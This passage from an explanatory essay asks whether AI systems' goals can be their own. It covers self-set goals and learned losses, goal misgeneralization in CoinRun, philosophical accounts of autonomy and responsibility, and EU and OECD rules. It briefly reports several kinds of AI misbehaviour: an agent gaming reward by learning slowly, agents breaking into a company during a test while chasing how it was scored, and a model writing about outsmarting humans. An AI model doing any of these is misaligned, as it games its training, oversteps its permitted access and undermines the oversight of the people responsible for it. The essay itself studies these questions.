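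In his main example, the agent chooses a goal state and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. V is the true value of its present position, meaning the discounted reward it would actually collect if it pursued that goal. V̂ is its estimate of V. At each step, the agent can calculate a prediction error:

error = reward + 0.9 × estimate for the next state − estimate for the present state

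Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals by their expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect on the way to each goal. A prediction error is positive when things go better than expected.

Suppose a robot at A can reach its goal, G, through B, and the episode ends at G. Its estimates are 0.3 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.6 at G, all too low.

| State | Reward | 0.9 × next estimate | Present estimate | Error | Discounted error |
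|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| B | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.324 |

The discounted errors add up to 0.51. The true value at A is 0.81, and 0.81 minus the estimate of 0.30 is also 0.51. This is no coincidence, because the estimates for B and G each enter the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. In general, as long as the estimates stay fixed while the errors are added up,

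expected prediction error = V − V̂

The robot therefore favours goals that it underrates. If it has already learned the way to a charger one step away, V and V̂ are both 0.9 and the difference is zero. A room it can't enter also scores zero if V̂ is accurate. A goal with a true value of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.6 scores −0.4. An agent that only maximised value would go to the charger every time. Gershman's agent would choose G. Once it had learned the route, its estimate would rise to 0.81, G would score zero, and the agent would choose another goal.

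An agent that sets its own rewards would gain nothing here by declaring everything rewarding, because an agent that expects a reward everywhere never gets more reward than it expects. It could, however, deliberately learn slowly so that rewards kept exceeding its expectations. To counter this, Gershman proposes scoring goals by a weighted average of V and the expected prediction error, so that an agent that failed to learn would lose value.

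The proposal has a practical difficulty. If the agent knew V, it would use V as its estimate and the difference would vanish, so it needs another way to predict which of its estimates are too low. Gershman accepts that the agent has to make this prediction, and says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He reports no test of it on a machine and leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

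Gershman cites evidence from an experiment by Chu and Schulz, in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils fixed to the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those told to play tended to jump. Gershman suggests that children choose goals whose outcomes they can't yet predict, and so learn more. The result fits his rule, but the children might also have jumped simply because they liked jumping.

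Gershman says that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other. He prefers expected prediction error because it meets criteria he finds intuitive. For example, an agent should cover a broad range of goals, reach new ones efficiently and not easily deceive itself. He wants broad coverage because many researchers believe general intelligence requires it. If someone built this agent, it would use its own expectations to select each goal, following a rule that Gershman chose for his own reasons.

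### Learning the loss function

Researchers can also let a machine learn its own loss. A program free to write any loss could write one that is always zero, so researchers usually tie the learned loss to an outside measure of performance. Gershman therefore does not count such losses as truly subjective.

The best-known work of this kind comes from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a computer could find a whole learning rule by itself, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. People had worked out the existing rules, including the prediction error in the example above, by hand over many years. The computer found a rule with its own alternative to value estimates. It used only toy environments to find the rule, but agents that used the rule also learned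 to play Atari games.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor called DiscoRL. Each agent outputs its actions together with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, uses these predictions and the agent's rewards to produce the loss. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its loss doesn't help the agents improve. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment. The computer then calculates how a small change to each meta-network weight would have affected the agents' performance.

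Suppose the meta-network had only one weight. If agents averaged 200 points when the weight was 0.10 and 204 when it was 0.11, the computer would raise the weight. Repeating this many times for all the weights turns a random rule into an effective one. The released version produces targets for the agent's actions, its predictions of value and some other internal quantities, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

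Oh and colleagues learned a rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train new agents in two other families of games. They learned a second rule, Disco103, from all three families, and tested both rules on three games they had not used to learn either one. They report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more varied environments. Some of the predictions without assigned meanings contained information about upcoming large rewards.

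Nobody at DeepMind wrote this loss, and the researchers had to study it afterwards to find out what it had learned to predict. However, the reward in each game still defined good performance, and people had designed the games. If the hospital in the earlier example learned a loss this way, it might not have to choose between squared and absolute error, but it would still have to choose a measure of success for the meta-network to increase. If that measure were accuracy at predicting cost, the learned loss would train the hospital's model to predict cost.

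### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated the supply of training problems. Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. Experts usually have to collect these problems. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes the problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter computes the answers by running code.

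Each problem has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, and the input is 3. Python runs it and returns 7. The model can then practise on any part of this triplet:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that also gets some hidden pairs right.

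Infinitely many programs fit any list of input-output pairs, so the model also writes a short description of the program as a hint.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it receives nothing when s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once gives the proposer 0.875, one it gets right twice gives 0.75, and one it gets right six times gives 0.25. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

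This reward also fits Gershman's definition of a subjective function, because it depends on what the model can currently do. If the reward for a problem is 0.75 early in training, it will drop to zero once the model always solves that problem.

The main test used a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 that was already specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 collected problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with fourteen billion.

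Training on self-set tasks did not beat training on collected problems for every model. When Zhao and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1, the average score rose from 16.0 to 19.2, but an existing method that used collected problems had reached 20.5.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using the general version of Qwen2.5, which scored 39.8 before training.

| Version of the system | Average score |
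|---|---|
| Complete | 46.8 |
| Model proposes problems but gets no training in proposing | 45.4 |
| Model proposes problems without seeing earlier ones | 43.8 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 43.8 |
| Deduction only | 43.3 |

Training the model to propose better problems added only 1.4 points. Using all three human-designed types of problem, rather than deduction alone, added 3.5 points. These figures come from one base model, so the exact differences may not carry over to others. Based on them, more of the improvement seems to have come from a good practice format and a reliable way to check answers than from the model learning which problems to set.

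Zhao and colleagues write that the learner generates its tasks and goals entirely by itself. It does generate the individual programs, but the researchers limited these to programs that give the same output each time and do not use certain risky software packages. They also started from a model that had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code.

| System | What the machine supplies | What people chose about the tasks | What people chose as the standard | Environment |
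|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachkov and colleagues' agent | Tasks, in words | The system prompt and base model | Encouragement to be curious, in the prompt | The folder holding its code |
| Gershman's proposal | The next goal state | The form that a goal can take | Expected prediction error | Whatever the builder provides |
| DiscoRL | The loss | The families of games | Reward in each game | Computer games |
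| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | Three types of problem, and filters | A formula for difficulty, and correct answers | Python |

In each row, the machine supplies something an engineer would once have written, and people supply the standard it has to meet. This supports the origin claim for these four systems, but it does not establish that every possible system would need a standard from a person. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, that a future model might learn how to turn its proposals into valid problems, which the filters and Python do in their system. The researchers would then have to choose how to judge that learning, or leave that choice to something else they had built.

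### Who starts the work

Most commercial agents are not designed to invent goals, but they work for longer and longer without instructions, and some are active when nobody is using them. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) proposes testing whether this activity is self-directed by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event and seeing whether the system still does anything. He scored six products from 0 to 5 on seven aspects of agency, once while in use and once while idle. Three agents built to carry out tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged between 2.29 and 2.43 while in use and between 0.57 and 1.86 while idle. He attributes everything they did while idle to schedules that users had set.

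Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test. The ranking is weak evidence because Presgraves developed Airi and was the only scorer. He had also used Airi for eleven months, but scored the other products mainly from public documentation. The test is hard to apply because any running program needs something to wake it. Presgraves counts a timer as a trigger only if the resulting activity can be predicted from the timer's rule. Airi's highest score for forming goals while idle depends on that distinction.

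Scientific research is a more demanding case, since much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing what to work on. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

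The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and both have an interest in seeming advanced and in control.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements are compatible, because leading a piece of work is different from deciding that it should be done. If a laboratory asks for a cheaper way to train a model, a system might choose the experiments, drop the ones that fail and write up the results, leading most of the project without having chosen its aim. The distinction becomes less clear as the request becomes vaguer. If the laboratory asks only for "useful research", the system's tendencies will determine much of what gets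 done, just as they led Nachkov and colleagues' agent to write calculators. A manager who reviews each proposal can reject bad ones but cannot consider projects the system never suggested.

### Goals that nobody intended

Nachkov and colleagues intended their agent to choose its own tasks, and Zhao and colleagues intended their model to write its own problems, but training can also produce goals that nobody planned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they were pursuing something other than the coin.

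The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that aimed for the coin and one that aimed for the right-hand end would have earned the same reward in every game, so more training on such levels could not have favoured one over the other. Similarly, in the example with eight kinds of patient, two learners agreed on all five labels and disagreed about the other three kinds. An inductive bias determined which goal the agents learned. "Keep going right" may be easier for a network to learn than "find the coin", and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks tend to represent easy features more strongly.

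The designers could have prevented the problem by varying the coin's position during training, and Langosco and co-authors found that varying it in even a small share of levels helped. This fix depends on knowing which two goals to separate. In a more complex task, many goals may earn the same reward in training, including some that no one has thought of.

Language models are a harder case because it is less clear whether they have stable goals at all. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and co-authors repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and answers that fit this pattern can be summarised by giving each outcome a single number, its utility. Larger models gave more consistent answers. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others, and probably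 no developer had asked for them.

Critics doubt that these answers reveal preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed that models' answers to survey questions can change with small details of presentation, and that a model forced to pick one of two options can look partial even when it would have chosen a neutral answer if offered one. Consistent answers to one style of question are therefore weak evidence of a goal that guides a model's behaviour elsewhere. CoinRun is stronger evidence because the researchers watched what the agents did. The same kind of evidence exists for more capable systems. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test was scored.

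In these cases, the origin claim holds for the history of the learned goal but not for its content. People designed CoinRun, put the coin at the end and chose the reward, and without those decisions the agents would not have learned to run to the right. But nobody chose running to the right as a goal, and the designers could not have predicted from a complete list of their decisions which of the two goals the agents would learn. The history does not settle whether such a goal counts as the machine's own.

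The gap between what people choose and what they get can also grow in systems that generate their own tasks. The Absolute Zero model is given some of its earlier problems whenever it proposes a new one, so a few chance proposals at the start can influence what it trains on later, and two runs with identical settings could diverge. Unlike the designers of CoinRun, who could look through the levels beforehand and notice where the coin was, Zhao and colleagues could not inspect the problems in advance, because the model generated them during training.

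Zhao and colleagues found that the version based on Llama had unexpectedly written, while proposing a problem, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage does not show that the model had this aim, since language models can reproduce almost any kind of text. Zhao and colleagues still concluded that people need to oversee this kind of system, even though fewer are needed to write its problems. Their benchmarks for code and mathematics could not have revealed the passage, because they score only the answers.

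## Whether a machine's goal can be its own, and who answers for it

Whether the CoinRun agents' unintended goal was their own depends on what makes a goal anyone's own. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, mostly with examples of people who are addicted, brainwashed or strictly brought up. Kant described autonomy as giving oneself the law, but engineers often use the word for something much weaker. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) calls a system weakly autonomous if it chooses its own means to goals that others set, and strongly autonomous if it also sets its own goals and values.

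### The regress argument

One argument that no machine can be strongly autonomous starts from how a system comes to have a goal:

1. A system that generates goals could have generated different ones, so some criterion selects the goals it pursues.
2. The system may have chosen this criterion itself, but only by using a further criterion.
3. The system has existed for a finite time, so the series ends with a criterion that it did not choose.
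4. People supplied that last criterion, either by writing it into the system or by setting up the training that produced it.
5. A goal is not a system's own if it depends on a criterion that somebody else supplied.
6. Therefore no goal that a machine generates is its own.

Several designs for goal-setting machines fit steps 1 to 3. Gershman's agent would choose its goals by expected prediction error, a criterion that Gershman picked. Witkowski and Stathis designed agents to set their own agenda of goals, but gave them a preference ordering that ultimately determines which goals they choose (Totschnig, 2020, *Fully Autonomous AI*). Yamada proposes a function that would let a system rewrite its own standards of evaluation, but the system would need some way to tell a better standard from a worse one.

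Step 4 is less secure, because "supplied" can mean either "caused" or "picked". The designers of CoinRun caused their agents to run to the right, but did not pick that goal. If "supplied" means "caused", step 4 is true of the systems described so far, but step 5 implies that a person's goal is not their own whenever they have it because of what other people did. If it means "picked", step 5 is more plausible, but step 4 is false of the CoinRun agents.

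### The same argument applied to people

Steps 1 to 3 also apply to people. Suppose a ten-year-old girl decides to become a vet because she likes animals and wants her parents to be proud of her. She chose neither motive. If she later decides to care less about her parents' approval, she may do so because she has come to value independence, and that value has earlier causes too. In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson used a regress of this kind to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

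Evolution gave people hunger, fear of pain and affection for their children, and parents and teachers supplied many of their other criteria. Under step 5, most human goals would therefore not be people's own either. Someone who accepts this can keep the regress argument, but the argument then does not distinguish machines from people. Avoiding this conclusion requires replacing step 5 with a condition that people meet and machines do not.

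A goal may be one's own even if someone else intended one to have it. The fact that designers have intentions and evolution has none therefore does not show that a machine's goal cannot be its own. Parents who take a child to church every Sunday usually intend the child to become religious, and the adult's faith may still be her own. Generations of breeders selected sheepdogs for their urge to herd, yet the urge seems to belong to the dog as much as the urge to hunt belongs to a wolf. Excluding intended goals also would not rule out the CoinRun agents' goal, since nobody intended it. Philosophers have proposed three other kinds of condition for a goal to be one's own, based on how it fits one's other attitudes, how one acquired it, or what kind of thing one is.

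### Fit with higher-order attitudes

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) compares three drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes it he acts against the desire he most identifies with. Another is equally addicted but glad of it. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. On a structural account like Frankfurt's, a desire is fully a person's own if it fits that person's attitudes toward their desires, whatever its source.

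On this account, therefore, a goal that came from humans can still be a machine's own, but only if the machine has higher-order attitudes. A program that only maximises a reward resembles the wanton. Engineers could add a component that reviews the program's goals, but reviewing a goal does not necessarily involve having an attitude towards it. For example, Absolute Zero's filters reject programs that give different outputs each time, but it would be odd to say that the system disapproves of them. A language model can write that it endorses its goals, but such statements are weak evidence if they change with the wording of the question, as models' survey answers do.

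The main objection to structural accounts is that somebody could implant the higher-order attitude too. Suppose a neuroscientist operates on the unwilling addict overnight, and the addict wakes up wholeheartedly in favour of his addiction. The craving now fits his other attitudes, so on a structural account it should count as his own, though many people would say that the neuroscientist has taken him over. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that someone given a whole new character by a manipulator is responsible for what that character leads him to do. Everyone's character has causes outside their control, and the addict's present attitudes are the same whether they came from surgery or from a slow change of heart. Anyone who accepts this reply would have to give up step 5 of the regress argument.

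### How the goal came about

Those who think the neuroscientist's victim has lost something usually favour a historical account. In *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele (1995) imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values and remove any competing ones. Although the two women now have the same attitudes, Mele argues that only Ann's devotion is her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot shed.

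John Christman's version is roughly that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she acquired it, provided that nothing distorted her reflection. The vet's daughter who joins the family practice may pass this test even though her father encouraged her from infancy.

If a machine had goals, Mele's condition would make its original goals easier to defend as its own than those it gained through retraining. A network that starts with random weights has no values and no ability to control its mental life, so its first training cannot bypass that ability. If the trained system did have goals and could reflect on them, retraining it to have different goals would be more like what happened to Beth. Christman's test is difficult to apply to machines because the training that gives a system its goals can also shape how it reflects on them. If developers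 rewarded a system for approving of its training, its approval would be weak evidence that the goals were its own.

In a later book, *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so she can calculate everything that will follow from a given arrangement of atoms. She assembles a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a sane and reflective man who will deliberate carefully and decide on an action that brings about the event.

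Nobody brainwashed Ernie, and his values developed as other people's do, but many people feel that he is not free because he is carrying out Diana's plan. If the same atoms had come together by ordinary conception, he would have lived the same life. Defenders of historical accounts must either accept that Ernie's goals are his own even though a designer settled everything he does, or exclude them because Diana planned them and explain why her intention matters when it made no difference to how he thinks or what he does.

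A defender of historical accounts can accept that Ernie's goals are his own and explain the feeling that they aren't by how unusual the story is. People have no more control over the ordinary causes of their character than Ernie has over Diana's plan. Mele takes no position on whether determinism rules out free action.

The developers of machine learning systems have much less control than Diana. She knew what Ernie would do thirty years later, but the designers of CoinRun could not tell what their agents would do when the coin moved. If Ernie's goals are his own, then being designed by people does not by itself prevent a machine's goals from being its own. If Ernie's goals are not his own because Diana intended the result, that reason does not apply to a goal that a machine learned by accident. A machine would still need to be able to deliberate and reflect as Ernie does, and an agent that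 only learned to run to the right cannot.

### Whether the system keeps itself alive

Another reason for denying that machines have goals of their own comes from biology. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that a system has its own goals only if it produces and maintains itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger similarly argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets both its target and its environment from an outside agent.

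A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses the sugar to repair and rebuild itself, and without food it eventually falls apart. A robot may head for its charger when its battery runs low, but if it doesn't get there, it sits undamaged until someone plugs it in. Nothing is at stake for the robot, so an observer can call the empty battery a failure only because of what its engineers wanted. The same objection applies to Su's simulated systems, for which eating mattered because Su had decided that they should "live better".

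However, many human goals do not serve self-maintenance. A hunger striker pursues a political goal by refusing the food that keeps her alive, and few goals are more clearly a person's own. Defenders of biological accounts can reply that self-maintenance explains how anything can matter to a creature in the first place, and that a creature with a complex enough mind can then come to care about other things, even enough to die for them. This reply accounts for the hunger striker, but it makes it harder to explain why a machine could not come to care about something in a way that doesn't begin with self-maintenance.

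Biological accounts also don't support step 5. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium whose genome they had assembled from synthetic DNA, mostly copied from a natural species. It fed, repaired itself and divided, so on a biological account its need for food was its own, even though people had put its genome together. Froese and Ziemke likewise leave room for artificial systems that maintain themselves. They object to how existing robots are organised, and their objection would apply equally to a robot that had assembled itself by chance.

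### Whether a machine could revise its final goal

None of these accounts explains how a machine might change a goal that people gave it. Many writers on advanced AI believe that a rational machine would never change its final goal, the goal that all its other goals serve. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. In this argument, the machine judges every action by its current final goal. A machine whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would not adopt the goal of making postage stamps instead, because it would then make fewer paper clips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that keeps the paper clip goal until it has turned the whole universe into paper clips.

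People sometimes change what they live for, as when a political activist gives up her cause for her family. Defenders of the finality argument answer that evolution left people with competing motives, so the activist never had a single final goal, whereas an engineer could give a machine one. They also warn against assuming that a machine would find paper clips as pointless as people do.

Totschnig replies that a machine's goals cannot stay separate from its beliefs. First, the machine has to interpret its goal. In an example he takes from Steve Petersen, a machine making paper clips has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it, and it is unclear whether its bent pieces of wire are still paper clips. Specifying the alloy and shape precisely would not solve the problem permanently, because technical terms rest on scientific theories. A goal that mentioned phlogiston, a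 substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, would be baffling today. The machine would have to decide whether to follow what the people who wrote the goal meant or what they would have meant if they had known more. Totschnig counts this as the machine deciding for itself what its goal is.

Totschnig also argues that a goal has force only because some value supports it. A machine with a general understanding of the world would know this, and would ask why paper clips were worth pursuing. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual's own will. Whichever view is right, Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

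But a machine could discover that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. People still like sugar after learning that evolution gave them the taste for it when it was scarce. The discovery would change the machine's behaviour only if it were already disposed to drop goals it could not justify, and this disposition is a criterion of the kind at issue in the regress argument. A post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022) also suggests that Totschnig is projecting human self-images onto AI. Totschnig says his opponents have the wrong picture because they model a future general AI on today's narrow programs. He thinks a general AI would regard a goal without a basis in some value as moot. That is convincing only if understanding a reason includes being moved by it, which philosophers dispute even for people.

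*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a reply by a computer scientist, gives a simpler reason to doubt the finality argument. A machine cannot predict the effects of its actions perfectly, so it might change its goal by mistake. If it is short of time, it might also settle for a good enough action, even one that alters its goal, instead of searching for the best.

Dennis also doubts that a machine must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines one that makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something else people need, always with the aim of serving humanity. She expects Totschnig to deny that it is fully autonomous, because its highest goal never changes. Yet many people would call it autonomous. Human lives offer some support for her doubt, since a mother who could never stop caring about her children still seems to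 have that goal as her own.

### The responsibility gap

Whether a machine's goal is its own does not determine who should answer for the harm the machine does. A dog that chases sheep has its own motives, but the farmer will hold its owner responsible. Employers may likewise have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, although employees have goals of their own.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines create a special problem of responsibility. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects candles to explode. A machine that changes its own rules while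 in use fits neither case, because neither its user nor its manufacturer can predict its behaviour.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting time across all passengers, but could not have predicted this delay. In another example, a vehicle on Mars learns from video images which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the method was appropriate and that the decision depended on facts the vehicle collected after landing. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it will face more and more cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

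One reply is that whoever chose the machine's target and put it to use remains answerable for those choices. Suppose that under one way of running the lifts, 99 passengers wait 30 seconds each and one waits 30 minutes, an average of about 48 seconds. Under another, all 100 passengers wait 50 seconds. A system that minimises the average will choose the first and leave one person stranded. The manufacturer could not have known that this executive would be stranded on this day, but it could have worked out that the target allowed such delays, and it could have penalised long waits more heavily.

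The Mars programmer also chose to assume that ground which looks similar is similarly easy to cross. This may have been the best assumption available, in which case the programmer can justify it and nobody is to blame. But somebody can still explain why the vehicle relied on it.

Matthias recognises some of these choices in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer was correct to prefer the less dangerous error, and so cannot justly be held responsible for a particular false alarm if the program's limitations were known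 beforehand. But that preference is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, and a patient who has had a false alarm can still ask for the reasons behind it.

The disagreement is partly about the word "responsible". Matthias mentions that it can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, or being a fair object of reactions such as resentment or praise. The reply about choices works well for explanation but less well for blame when many people shaped the result. With the health-care programme that ranked patients by cost, the manufacturer that chose the label and the hospital that used the scores could each explain its own part without accepting blame for the whole.

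There may also be harms that no careful person would have foreseen. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. Society can therefore compensate victims without finding a culprit. But a company that releases a system knowing it will set goals the company cannot predict has still chosen to take that risk, and can be asked to justify that choice.

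### How the OECD changed its definition

International policymakers once assumed that people define a machine's objectives. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its members approved a new definition without the words "human-defined". It refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and describes a system as inferring from its input how to generate outputs.

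An explanatory post from the OECD attributes the change to a scientific consensus that objectives can be explicit or implicit. They are explicit when a developer programs them directly. They can also be implicit in rules a person has specified, or arise when a system can learn new objectives. The post's examples include a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without "knowing" that they exist to protect lives, and ChatGPT, whose objectives come partly from imitating human text and partly from training on people's feedback.

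The post gives its authors' views, not necessarily the OECD's official position. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* says only that this part of the revision clarifies that objectives may be explicit or implicit. People still wrote the traffic rules, the text and the feedback in the post's examples, so the revision is poor evidence that governments now believe machines have goals of their own. It does allow for objectives that nobody stated. This is useful because, under the old wording, a developer might have argued that a system that learned its objective was not an AI system.

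### What developers must record in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also defines AI systems by "explicit or implicit objectives" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*), but it requires developers of high-risk systems to state what they designed those systems to do. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, and some that are parts of regulated products such as medical devices.

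The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires developers to record in a technical file the system's intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions. They must also describe how they obtained and labelled the data where relevant, explain why their performance measures are appropriate, and identify foreseeable unintended outcomes. If the hospital's model counted as high-risk, its developer might have to write that it minimises the squared error in next year's predicted cost, and that this assumes patients who cost more need more care. A reader could then question that assumption without seeing the code.

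The file is for the authorities and the bodies that check compliance, so patients may never see it. Annex IV requires the reasons behind a choice but does not expressly require a list of the targets the developer rejected. A developer can also accurately describe what a system was designed to optimise without knowing what it learned to pursue, as the designers of CoinRun could have done by writing "reaching the coin".

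This duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the rules for regulated products. The amendments left the wording about optimisation unchanged, but smaller companies will be able to provide the information on a simplified form.

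Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a similar duty under a separate annex, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They too must state what the model is designed to optimise for. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025.

High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that bought a high-risk system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore keep using it without anyone having to produce the file.
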